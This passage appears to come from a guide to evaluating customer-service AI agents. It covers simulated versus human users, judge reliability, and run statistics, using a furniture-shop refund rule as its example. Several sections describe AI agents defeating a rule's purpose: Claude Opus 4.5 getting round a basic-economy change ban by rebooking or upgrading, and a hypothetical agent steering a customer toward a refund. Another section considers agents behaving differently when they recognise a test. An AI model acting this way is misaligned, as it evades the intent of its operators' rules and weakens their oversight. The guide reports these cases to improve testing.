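For participants in the United States, the gap was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with people. Some of the first difference is probably due to chance, because five failures in a row do not mean that a task is impossible. But simulated users evidently do not always make tasks easier for the agent.

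The simulator's accuracy also varied by group. These figures are for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 people in each group:

| Participants | Gap from simulated users (points) | Agent's success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

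The differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference too large to be due to chance. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The dialect difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. A shop that tested only with simulated users would not find out that its agent served some customers worse than others.

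Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones to see who had caused each failure. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5 per cent of those with humans. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0 per cent and 62.2 per cent respectively. The people playing customers misread their instructions or carried out only part of them, and real customers are presumably no more exact. Simulation therefore gives the tester relatively few chances to see how an agent handles a customer's mistake.

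### When the simulator changes the result

Changing only the simulated user's model can change the agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models as the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or the published tasks may have been in its training data.

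The rate of rule-breaking can shift even more than the rate of task success. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. It counted *unauthorized writes*, where the agent changes the bank's records before verifying the customer's identity. It also tested agents with skill files, which are plain-language instructions for handling each kind of request. The table gives the percentage of tasks with an unauthorized write.

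| Agent's model | Simulated user's model | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 32.0 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7 | 15.6 |

With GPT-4o-mini as the customer, Qwen appeared to skip verification in almost a third of the tasks, and the skill files appeared to fix most of this. With DeepSeek as the customer, there was little to fix and the skill files made no difference. Lim and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, played the customer's part in verification too poorly, so Qwen changed the records without verification in more conversations. They ran each task only once per condition, but a drop from 32.0 to 10.4 per cent is too large to be chance alone.

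Haiku's rate rose instead, from 34.7 to 41.7 per cent. A stronger simulated user therefore does not always make the agent appear to follow the rules better, so the tester cannot apply a standard correction. Haiku's problem and the improvement from the skill files appeared with both simulated users, which makes these two findings more credible than the ones about Qwen.

The furniture shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its agent refunds Ruth at once in 30 per cent of runs with one simulated version of her and 10 per cent with another. The first may repeat "just refund me" before the agent has looked up the stock, while the second waits for an answer. Both fit the description. The owner needs to know how often her real customers press the agent like that to tell which figure is more accurate.

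### Drift between versions of the agent

Two versions of an agent may end up talking to different customers, even when the same model plays the customer from the same description. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this *user drift* in *The Illusion of Intervention*. It happens because the description leaves most facts about the person open, and the model fills them in from everything it reads, including the agent's messages.

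In one example, two simulated users both start as a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model simulating the users may turn the first man into a serious athlete and the second into someone less active. If the second man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may be easier to please.

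This cannot happen in an experiment that assigns real people to the two coaches at random. A person's history is fixed before the conversation starts, so the two groups are alike on average. A simulated user's history takes shape during the conversation. In simplified notation, with a for the version of the agent, L for the description and x for the kind of person the simulated user turns into, the average result is

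average result = Σₓ (average result for person x with version a) × P(x | a, L)

With real people, the last term would be P(x | L), the same for both versions.

Suppose that customers who have assembled furniture before accept a spare leg 90 per cent of the time, and other customers 40 per cent, whichever version of the shop's agent they talk to (all figures are invented). With the old version, half of the simulated customers turn out to have assembled furniture, so 65 per cent accept. The new version writes "it's just four screws", and 80 per cent of its simulated customers turn out to have assembled furniture, so 80 per cent accept. The new version seems 15 points better at persuading customers to take the leg, but the whole increase comes from the larger share of simulated customers who have assembled furniture.

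Lin and colleagues detect drift with *negative controls*, questions about something that the agent cannot have changed. After the conversation, the tester asks the simulated user such a question in a separate copy, so that the answer cannot affect anything else. The difference between the two versions is

TVD = ½ × Σ_z |P(z | version 1) − P(z | version 2)|

where z runs over the possible answers. TVD stands for total variation distance, which is 0 if the answers are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap. At the furniture shop, the question could be "Had you ever assembled furniture before today?" If 50 per cent answer yes with the old version and 80 per cent with the new one, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Chance alone produces some distance in small samples, so the tester should also compare two batches of runs with the same version.

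In one experiment, simulated users defined only by age and sex talked to an agent that either praised or criticised a film. The researchers then asked the simulated users about matters such as race, citizenship and political party. For several models, the answers depended on whether the agent had praised or criticised the film. Two of the smaller and older models showed very little drift when the topic was a film.

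Settling more facts in advance can reduce the drift. Lin and colleagues asked simulated users for more details about themselves, picked one of the answers at random and added it to the description for both versions. This often reduced drift, but not for every model. In a related experiment with survey questions, adding general facts such as region, income and education at first increased the drift for some models. Facts closely connected to the question worked better. Ruth's description should therefore say whether she has assembled furniture before and whether she owns a screwdriver, rather than give her income. It already specifies far more than age and sex, so she probably drifts less than the simulated users in these experiments, but the tester can easily check this.

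Comparing versions of an agent using simulated users may also understate how much a change to the agent matters to customers. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes 2,000 simulated conversations in which the user's goals partly conflicted with the AI's, followed by a study with real people. The results depended mostly on how extraverted and agreeable the user was in the simulations, but mostly on the AI's attributes in the study with real people.

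### Whether the agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises it is in a test might follow the rules more carefully than usual, so that the test understates the habit. Or it might refund the table more freely because no real money is involved.

Simulated tests contain many clues that the customer isn't real. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, when GPT-5-mini played the customer with the standard prompt, 59 per cent of its messages contained long dashes, compared with 1.7 per cent of messages from people. Made-up names, tidy records and a clock that always shows the same date are also clues. If the benchmark is public, the agent's model may have seen the tasks in training. Seshadri and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly because it came out before τ-bench.

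The comparisons with real people do not show how much recognition matters, because replacing the simulated user with a person changes the length, order and tone of the messages as well as the clues. Any of these changes could affect the agent.

To check whether the agent recognises that it is being tested, the furniture shop's tester can search the model's reasoning, if it is available, for remarks about tests or simulations, although finding none proves little. The tester can also replace Ruth's opening message with ones that real customers wrote about similar damage, after removing their personal details. If the agent then gives more or fewer early refunds on the same facts, the wording of the simulated message is affecting its decisions, whether or not it has recognised the test, and the tester should use real openings from then on.

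### Why simulated users are still useful

Testing with people is slower than testing with simulated users, whose conversations can run in parallel overnight. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, the 1,512 conversations in AgenTest's adaptive test would take people at least 220 hours, and the shop would need more conversations after every change to the agent.

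Tests with simulated users are also repeatable. The tester can reset the warehouse stock to the same fourteen legs and send Ruth to three versions of the agent, including one with the rule reversed. A real customer who has already received her £240 cannot repeat the complaint as if for the first time.

Simulated users can find faults that a few people would miss. In the SAGE experiments, real people talking to the sales agent exposed 14.0 distinct errors on average, fewer than half as many as the simulated customers did. A fault is real even if an unrealistic customer uncovered it. The evidence against simulators mainly concerns rates and comparisons, such as how often customers get an early refund or whether a new version of the agent is better.

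### A routine for checking the simulated user

The tester should start by reading a sample of traces for mistakes by the simulated user, including traces that the agent passed. If Ruth asks for a spare leg herself, her mistake produces a pass, so a tester who reads only failures will never see it. For each trace, the tester can ask:

- Did Ruth state anything that contradicts her description or does not appear in it?
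- Did she bring up spare parts before the agent did?
- Did she give the order number or mention the dinner too early?
- Did she accept or refuse an offer when the description said otherwise?
- Did she leave while the agent was still working or waiting for an answer?

Runs in which Ruth makes a serious mistake should not count, whether the agent passed or failed, because excluding only the failures would inflate the agent's pass rate. Recording how many runs are excluded for each version of the agent is also useful, because a version that confuses Ruth may cause more of her mistakes.

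Automatic checks can help, but they miss many faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports how well several measures detect faults deliberately put into simulated users. In comparisons of single conversations, the combined score ranked the faultless one higher 70 per cent of the time if the fault concerned the user's goal, but only 56 per cent of the time if the simulated user unduly favoured the agent. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The furniture shop can plant faults in its simulated users to test its reviewer, as with the scenarios.

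A trait in the description may also have no effect on what the simulated user does. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) tests for this by giving a model a long personal profile and an everyday errand that never mentions the trait, then checking whether the model still acts on it. The tester could write that Ruth hates assembling furniture, remove the instruction to accept a leg, and see whether she hesitates when the agent offers one.

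Next, the tester should run the same scenarios with simulated users that run on models from two developers, preferably not including the agent's own model. If the agent often refunds too early with both, the finding is less likely to depend on one model's way of playing Ruth. If the rates of early refunds differ, the tester should read the traces to see what the two customers did differently, then look for the same behaviour in the shop's real conversations. Averaging the two rates would hide the problem. When comparing two versions of the agent, the tester must use the same simulated users for both and check for drift.

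The last step is a smaller test with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a selection of easier and harder tasks from every area. The furniture shop could recruit people who do not know the damage rule and give them Ruth's facts and goal, but not the instructions about her manner. They would talk to the real agent, connected to a test copy of the order system so that no money moves. The group should include older people and people who write in different dialects, because an average could hide poor service to some of them.

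The tester then compares how people and simulated users open the conversation, how much they reveal at once, how often they push back and how often the agent refunds them too early. If the tester uses the human conversations to improve Ruth's description, the next comparison should use a new group of people. Otherwise Ruth may match the first group without becoming more like the shop's other customers.

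People recruited to play customers don't have a broken table at home. The shop's past complaints can partly make up for this, because they show how customers wrote when their own money was at stake. If customers rarely ask for a spare part themselves in the simulated chats, the role-plays and the past complaints, the owner can be fairly confident that the agent has to make the offer. If the rate of early refunds is 30 per cent with simulated users and 50 per cent with people, she should plan for the higher figure and use the simulated rate only to compare versions of the agent.

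## Deciding whether a conversation broke a rule

If the judge misses half of the violations, the owner gets the wrong rate of early refunds, however realistic the simulated customer is. The judge can compare the database with the expected one, check the trace against conditions written in code, or have a language model read the conversation. Most rules need more than one of these methods.

### The same refund by different routes

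Suppose the tester changes Ruth's description so that she turns down a spare leg because she doesn't trust herself to fit it. The agent should offer her one of the fourteen legs and refund the £240 only after she declines. If it refunds her as soon as she complains, the database ends up the same, with one refund of £240 on order 48213, so a final-state check passes the run even though the agent never offered the part.

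In the table, the coded condition requires the agent to look up the stock before calling the refund function. The language model checks whether the agent refunded Ruth before she had turned down a part.

| What the agent does | Final state | Coded condition | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the stock, offers a leg, hears no, refunds | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refunds at once | Pass | Fail | Fail |
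| Looks up the stock, doesn't mention legs, refunds | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Looks up the stock, offers a leg, hears no, promises a refund but never issues it | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Quan and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the runs in which AgenTest exposed a violation on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 59 per cent on Qwen-3.8-Flash, could not be identified as violations from the final state of the database alone. Most of these runs left the database unchanged. In the others, the agent broke a rule, for example by acting before the customer had said yes, but produced a state that it could also have reached within the rules.

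A final-state check could catch some of the hidden cases if the tester specified the scenario well. In some of these cases, the agent changed another customer's reservation, as when it let Alice add a bag to Bob's. The check would find the extra bag if the tester had specified that Bob's reservation should not change, but it still could not detect a missing question or offer.

Hidden violations also inflate success rates. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times each, and had GPT-5 judge the traces. The judge checked whether the agent had accurately described the policy, the tool results and its own actions, and whether it had obeyed the policy, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes contained at least one fault. When faulty runs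 no longer counted as successes, Mistral-Large-3's success rate in retail fell from 68 to 16 per cent and Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61 to 27 per cent, which reversed their ranking. But this scoring counts a wrong sum in a message the same as a forbidden cancellation, so the figures don't show how often the agents broke a rule that a business would care about.

τ-bench's search for required facts in the agent's messages has weaknesses of its own. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* recommends that such searches allow for negation and for agents that list every possible answer. An agent that writes "I can't refund the £240" has still written the number 240.

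### Conditions in code

Code is the best judge of anything that the trace records in a fixed form. For each refund at the furniture shop, a program can check that:

- the amount is no more than the customer paid (a condition on the arguments of the call);
- the order belongs to the customer who is writing (ownership);
- the agent looked up the stock first (order).

The tester should write these conditions before the run, because conditions written afterwards are easy to adjust to fit what the agent did. AgenTest starts with the rule under test and adds any other rules that govern the same tools and apply in the scenario. Next, it turns the *Then* part of each rule into conditions on the particular customer and order. For example, a refund call breaks "must not refund", and an agent that refunds without first offering a part breaks "must offer a part". In the runs with a plain customer, code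 carried out 492 of AgenTest's 579 checks (85 per cent).

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends judging the result rather than requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the tester did not expect. Judging the result cannot work for the furniture shop's rule, which is itself about order, but the tester should require only the order in the rule. The stock condition requires slightly more than the rule does. If the agent writes "I can send you a new leg" without looking up the stock and Ruth says no, the rule allows a refund, but the run fails the condition. The tester can still use the condition to pick out traces that need a closer look.

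A coded condition may also flag violations that nobody cares about. The policies of all three τ²-Bench agents forbid sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. In the plain runs, the agents broke this rule 69.3 per cent of the time on DeepSeek and 32.2 per cent on Qwen, whatever rule the run was meant to test. Quan and colleagues left these violations out of their counts. The furniture shop's tester should ask the owner whether such a rule matters before its violations dominate the results.

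The first conditions to write are those for tool calls that change data. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SABER* that each additional deviation in such a call reduced the odds of success by up to 92 per cent on τ-bench's airline tasks. Part of this effect comes from the scoring, since τ-bench judges success mainly by the contents of the database.

### Making a language model show its evidence

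Code cannot reliably detect whether a sentence offers the customer a part. "We've got legs for that table if you'd like one" is an offer, while "Some people just replace the leg" probably isn't. A language model can apply the owner's definition of an offer to such wording, but it may report an offer that the agent never made.

To prevent this, AgenTest requires the judge to support its verdict with quotations. The judge receives the condition, the original rule, the system prompt and the trace in order. Code then checks that the quoted words appear in the trace. If they don't, the condition remains undecided. The judge can still misinterpret a genuine quotation, but a person can quickly check the passage to see whether the verdict is reasonable.

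Omissions are hard to check because there is nothing to quote, so the tester can ask the judge for evidence that the agent followed the rule. For Ruth's refund, the judge would have to quote the agent offering a leg and Ruth turning it down, and code would check that both came before the refund call. If the judge cannot find both quotes, the run is a suspected violation and a person should read it.

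Anthropic also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, and using a separate judge for each question. People should decide the runs marked "Unknown", and the tester should report those runs separately until they do. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge finds an early refund in 50 of 200 runs, finds none in 140 and answers "Unknown" for ten. If its other verdicts are right, the true rate is between 25 and 30 per cent. Counting the ten as passes would be risky, because a conversation that is hard to judge may well have been hard for the agent to handle too.

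### How often the judge is right

Quan and colleagues compared the violations that each approach's own judge reported on the DeepSeek agents with their own reading of the traces.

| Approach | Share of reports confirmed | Number confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTest | 82.6% | 161 of 195 |
| IntellAgent | 46.5% | 93 of 200 |
| τ²-Bench | 25.0% | 7 of 28 |
| MANTRA | 5.7% | 16 of 281 |

The comparison is not entirely fair. τ²-Bench checks whether the agent completed the task, and an agent can fail a task without breaking a rule, for example by forgetting to process a return. MANTRA's tests told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so Quan and colleagues did not count it as a violation when an agent acted without the confirmation the policy required, or when it stopped to ask. MANTRA's 5.7 per cent is little evidence of how well its checks would work in an ordinary conversation. Also, the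 reviewers who decided whether AgenTest's judge was right were two of the paper's own authors.

AgenTest's judge agreed with the reviewers on 1,476 of 1,512 runs, or 97.6 per cent. Agreement was high partly because violations were rare. A judge that never reported any would have agreed on about 89 per cent of runs. By subtraction, 34 of the 36 disagreements were false alarms and two were missed violations. The false alarms mattered most in the runs with a plain customer, where the reviewers confirmed only 19 of 38 reports, compared with 142 of 157 in the runs that used interaction strategies. A judge's precision, the share of its reports that are correct, therefore depends partly on how common violations are.

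Cao and colleagues reported even higher precision. They read all 131 successful airline runs that GPT-5 had marked as faulty, and confirmed between 93.8 and 95.2 per cent of them, depending on the agent's model. Some of the false alarms were quibbles about wording, as when an agent said "forfeited" instead of the policy's "non-refundable". But they read only runs that GPT-5 had marked, so they could not tell how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents, so it judged some of its own conversations.

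### Combining many small judgments

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a judge that Meta uses for agents serving many businesses. A statement about delivery times may be true for one business and false for another, so the judge uses each business's own catalogue, price list and procedures. It also separates the agent's faults from gaps in the business's information. If the furniture shop's agent says there are no spare legs when the stock record lists fourteen, the agent is at fault. If the shop never supplied a stock record, the problem is missing information, which changing the agent won't fix.

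The judge is made up of many smaller judges, each answering one yes-or-no question. Some check whether the customer's request was clear and whether the agent understood it. Others check for invented facts, wrong actions, departures from the business's procedures, and missing or conflicting business information. Another group checks the outcome, such as whether the agent completed the task or handed it over properly.

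Fixed logical rules combine the answers and assign each conversation one of seven end states:

- full resolution
- partial resolution
- an invalid conversation that the agent handled well
- an unfinished conversation that the agent handled well
- a fault of the agent only
- a gap in the business's information only
- both a fault and a gap

The agent is ruled at fault if any of the relevant judges finds a fault, so their false alarms add up. If five judges each wrongly find a fault in 3 per cent of good conversations, independently, then together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 per cent, of those conversations. The verdict "a fault of the agent only" is even harder to get right, because the judge must both find the fault and rule out a gap in the information.

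Luo and Gao therefore measure the whole system, using the *net detection rate*:

NDR = TPR − FPR

The judge's score is its true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR). TPR is the share of real faults that the judge reports, and FPR is the share of faultless conversations in which it reports one. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Unlike precision, this score does not change merely because faults become rarer.

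In the first audit against labels that expert reviewers had checked, the judge had an NDR of −0.022 on agent faults. It had been in use for over a year, and measurements of its parts had looked acceptable. By the final audit, its NDR had reached 0.550 on agent faults and 0.686 on information gaps, compared with 0.611 and 0.553 for the human reviewers. At an NDR of 0.55, if the true rate of faults fell by 20 points, the measured rate would fall by only 11, assuming that the judge's error rates stayed the same.

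Combining human reviewers with the judge gave more accurate results than using either alone. A reviewer first labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's answer. If the two disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both answers and the judge's reasoning, then decides. For one agent, this procedure correctly identified whether the task had been completed 82.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the judge alone and 67.9 per cent for people alone. For a second agent, the procedure's accuracy was 81.7 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for either alone.

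These results come from one company and have no confidence intervals. The guidelines, the judge and the reviewers' training all changed during the same months, so nobody can tell which change helped most. The scores later levelled off, and the experts had to correct some of their own labels. Still, a judge scored about zero after a year in use, which is a good reason to check the final verdict as well as the parts that produce it.

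### Errors in the expected answer

Even a perfect judge gives the wrong verdict if the expected answer is wrong. Besides the answer keys that contradicted the policy, Princeton found wrong passenger details in τ-bench's airline tasks and impossible requests for dates that had already passed. Other companies found many of the mistakes that Sierra corrected in later versions. Sierra credits an audit by Amazon in particular, and several fixes from Anthropic.

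An expected answer may also be correct but incomplete. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* says the expected answer must include every final state a successful agent could reach. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks in which the database check penalised a legitimate alternative that another check on the same task accepted.

Faults like these can distort a score badly. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent. It scored 95 per cent after Anthropic fixed several problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup. One problem was a check that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991….

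Anthropic's remedy is to prepare a correct solution for each task and confirm that it passes every check. If a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, Anthropic also treats the task as probably broken. The furniture shop's tester can write by hand a correct conversation with Ruth and one in which the agent refunds her too early, then check that the judge passes the first and fails the second. The tester can also run an agent that does nothing, which is useful because such an agent passes many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

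### A permitted route that the author did not foresee

Anthropic describes a harder case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In τ²-Bench, the airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, and refusal was the correct response in the answer key. Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. Sometimes it cancelled the reservation and made a new one, on the grounds that this was not a modification. In other runs, it upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flights, since the ban no longer applied. It could then downgrade the passenger again.

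These runs counted as failures. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 per cent and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 per cent. After Anthropic corrected the tasks for the loopholes and other problems, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 per cent. Anthropic advises against using the original tasks to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

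There is a good case for passing such a run, because the agent obeyed the policy text it had and the customer got what she needed. Cancelling and rebooking was also the right solution for Mia Li, who had booked within the last 24 hours. Unless the policy explains the difference, an agent cannot easily tell that the same steps are acceptable for her but a way around the rules for someone else. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent's solution better for the user than the expected one.

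The case for failing the conversation is that the airline presumably sells basic economy cheaply because passengers cannot change their flights. If an agent can upgrade a passenger, move her flight and then downgrade her, the restriction is almost meaningless. A sensible employee would probably suspect this and ask a manager. Anthropic's system card also treats this as a concern, and describes the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions.

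The furniture shop's agent could do something similar. It might write, "I can send you a new leg, but you'd have to fit it yourself, and a refund would be much simpler." Ruth turns down the leg and gets her £240. Every check passes because the agent offered the part and she declined it before the refund. But the owner wrote the rule to avoid refunding £240 when a £9 leg would solve the problem, and the agent has talked her out of the cheaper solution.

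The tester should record such a run as one that kept the written rule but may have defeated its purpose, and let the owner decide whether that is acceptable. If she objects, the agent failed to meet a requirement that the written rule left out, and she might add that the agent must not discourage customers from accepting a part. Recording the run as a violation would wrongly suggest that the agent ignored its instructions, and recording it as a pass would hide the problem from her.

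The run may still reveal a habit. Anthropic thought that sympathy for customers in distress drove the behaviour, and the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning about a customer whose relative had died. When Anthropic stated in the policy that the aim was to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the loopholes. It apparently followed the rule once the purpose was clear, although a business can rarely foresee every route.

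### Auditing the judge by hand

A person should check the judge before anyone relies on its counts, and should read passes as well as failures. The furniture shop could do it like this:

1. **Draw two random samples**, one from the runs that the judge passed and one from those it failed. Read all the undecided runs too.
2. **Hide the verdict.** The reader gets the rule, the starting data and the full trace, but not the judge's answer, which could sway her.
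3. **Record the evidence.** She marks the run as a violation, as compliant or as unclear, and notes the message or tool call that settles it.
4. **Resolve disagreements.** A second person, ideally the owner, sees both answers and the judge's reasoning, and decides who was right.
5. **Find the source of each error.** It may be the judge, the reader, an ambiguous rule, the expected answer or a mistake by the simulated customer.

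*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) offers a useful sequence of questions for reviewing failed runs. It gave them to two language models to separate agent errors from faults in τ-bench's airline tasks, but a person can use them too. The reviewer first asks whether the agent clearly broke the written policy. If it did, the failure is genuine and the review can stop. If not, the reviewer asks whether the agent reasonably did what the customer wanted. The reviewer blames the task only if the agent passes both checks and a mistake or ambiguity in the task best explains the failure.

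The reader must weight the results of each sample by the number of runs it represents. In an invented example, the judge fails 60 of 200 runs and passes 140, and the reader checks 30 of each. She confirms 27 of the 30 failures and finds three violations among the 30 passes. That suggests 54 real violations among the 60 failures and 14 among the 140 passes, for a total of 68, or about 34 per cent of runs, compared with the 30 per cent the judge reported. By these estimates, the judge found 54 of the 68 violations (79 per cent) and wrongly failed 6 of the 132 compliant runs (5 per cent). The difference between those two rates, its net detection rate, is about 0.75. If she had read only the failures, she could have estimated the six false alarms but not the 14 missed violations.

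If violations are rare, a sample of the traces the judge passed may contain none, even if the judge is missing some. The tester can then create a few violations by taking traces in which the agent followed the rule and deleting the offer of a leg and Ruth's reply. If the judge still passes these traces, it is not checking for the offer.

After correcting the judge, the tester should audit it again on traces not used for the corrections. The tester should then run the corrected judge on all the old traces so that every count uses the same standard. The shop should repeat the audit whenever it changes the rule, the judge's model or instructions, or the agent's model, since a new agent may break the rule in ways that did not appear in earlier traces.

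## How many conversations to run and what the counts show

Suppose Ruth complains once, the agent offers her a leg and the judge correctly passes the run. The agent might still refund her £240 in the next run, because the agent and the simulated user both choose their words partly at random. Repeating the scenario shows how often the agent breaks the rule with Ruth, but finding out what it does with other customers requires different scenarios.

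Making the agent's model less random does not eliminate variation between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, with no simulated user. Each agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst rounds. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the likeliest next word. Tiny rounding differences on the servers can change a word, which then changes the rest of the run.

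Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this also changes the model's behaviour. The furniture shop should test its agent at the temperature it will use with customers.

### All successes or at least one

Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* with τ-bench to measure consistency. It is the chance that all of k runs of the same scenario succeed, averaged over scenarios. If a scenario has n runs and c of them succeed, the estimate is

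pass^k = average over scenarios of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

The similar-looking *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds:

pass@k = average over scenarios of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This makes sense in programming, where a developer can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but a furniture shop cannot take back a refund and try the conversation again.

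Suppose the tester runs Ruth's scenario 40 times and the agent refunds her too early in 6 runs, a failure rate of 15 per cent (these figures, like all those for the shop below, are invented). With 34 successes, pass^4 is 46,376 / 91,390, or about 0.51, while pass@4 is above 0.999. So there is a roughly even chance that at least one of four customers like Ruth will get an early refund, even though the agent follows the rule 85 per cent of the time.

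### Thinkingbox

*One Success Isn't Reliability* measured this gap on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 test tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each of 18 models tried every task 20 times, starting from the same data each time. The customer's opening message and facts stayed the same, but the model playing the customer could word its later replies differently. A run succeeded only if the agent made all the required changes to the data and no others. In 30 tasks, the agent's final message also had to meet certain requirements.

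| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 passed almost the same share of tasks on a single run, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every run and more than twice as many that it failed on every run. Opus 5 had the same result on every run for about two thirds of the tasks, compared with one third for GPT-5.4. A tester would therefore learn much more from one run per task with Opus 5 than with GPT-5.4, and would find and reproduce its failures more easily.

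The percentages in the third column are pass^20 by the formula above, which with 20 runs counts a task only if all 20 succeed. The paper instead raises each task's success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes then counts as 0.36 rather than 0, which helps to distinguish models on hard tasks but overstates consistency. GPT-5.4 scores 30.6 per cent by that method.

These figures measure whether agents finish the work, not whether habits lead them to break rules. In about 80 per cent of failures, averaged over the models, the main visible problem was that the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. GPT-4o had already shown the same inconsistency on τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024.

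### How much a count can tell

Six early refunds in 40 runs give an estimated rate of 15 per cent, but the true rate could be higher or lower. The textbook 95 per cent interval for an observed rate p in n runs is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), but it works badly for small samples. With one failure in 40, it runs from −2 to 7 per cent. With no failures, it runs from zero to zero, which would mean that the agent never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 results, the textbook 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time.

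They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent. For 6 failures in 40 runs, the Wilson interval is about 7 to 29 per cent. The owner might tolerate early refunds for one customer in 14 but not for more than one in four, so 40 runs may not be enough for her decision. With 60 failures in 400 runs, the rate would still be 15 per cent but the interval would narrow to about 12 to 19 per cent.

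A clean result leaves room for doubt too. An agent with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent has a one in 20 chance of getting through 40 runs without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure when the true rate is 2 per cent, the tester needs

n = log(0.05) / log(0.98) ≈ 148.3

which means 149 runs, and more if the judge misses some violations.

### Comparing two versions

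The tester changes the agent and runs Ruth's scenario another 40 times. This time the agent refunds too early only once. The rate has dropped from 15 to 2.5 per cent, which looks like a clear improvement.

Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the change made no difference, the seven failures in 80 runs would split 6–1 or more unevenly between the two versions, in either direction, about 11 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the improvement is not yet established.

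Bowyer and colleagues found that Fisher's test tends to be too cautious with small samples. Their Bayesian method, which starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, gives about a 97 per cent probability that the new version is better. That may be enough for the owner to prefer it, if the change is easy to make and does no harm elsewhere. But the tester should not report that the problem is solved, since one failure in 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 13 per cent.

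*AgentAssay* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a new version of an agent has got worse. It reports a failure only if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter. If a result meets neither that standard nor the one for a pass, the verdict is "inconclusive". A pass requires enough runs to detect a real decline, because otherwise a tester could pass almost any new version by running it only a few times.

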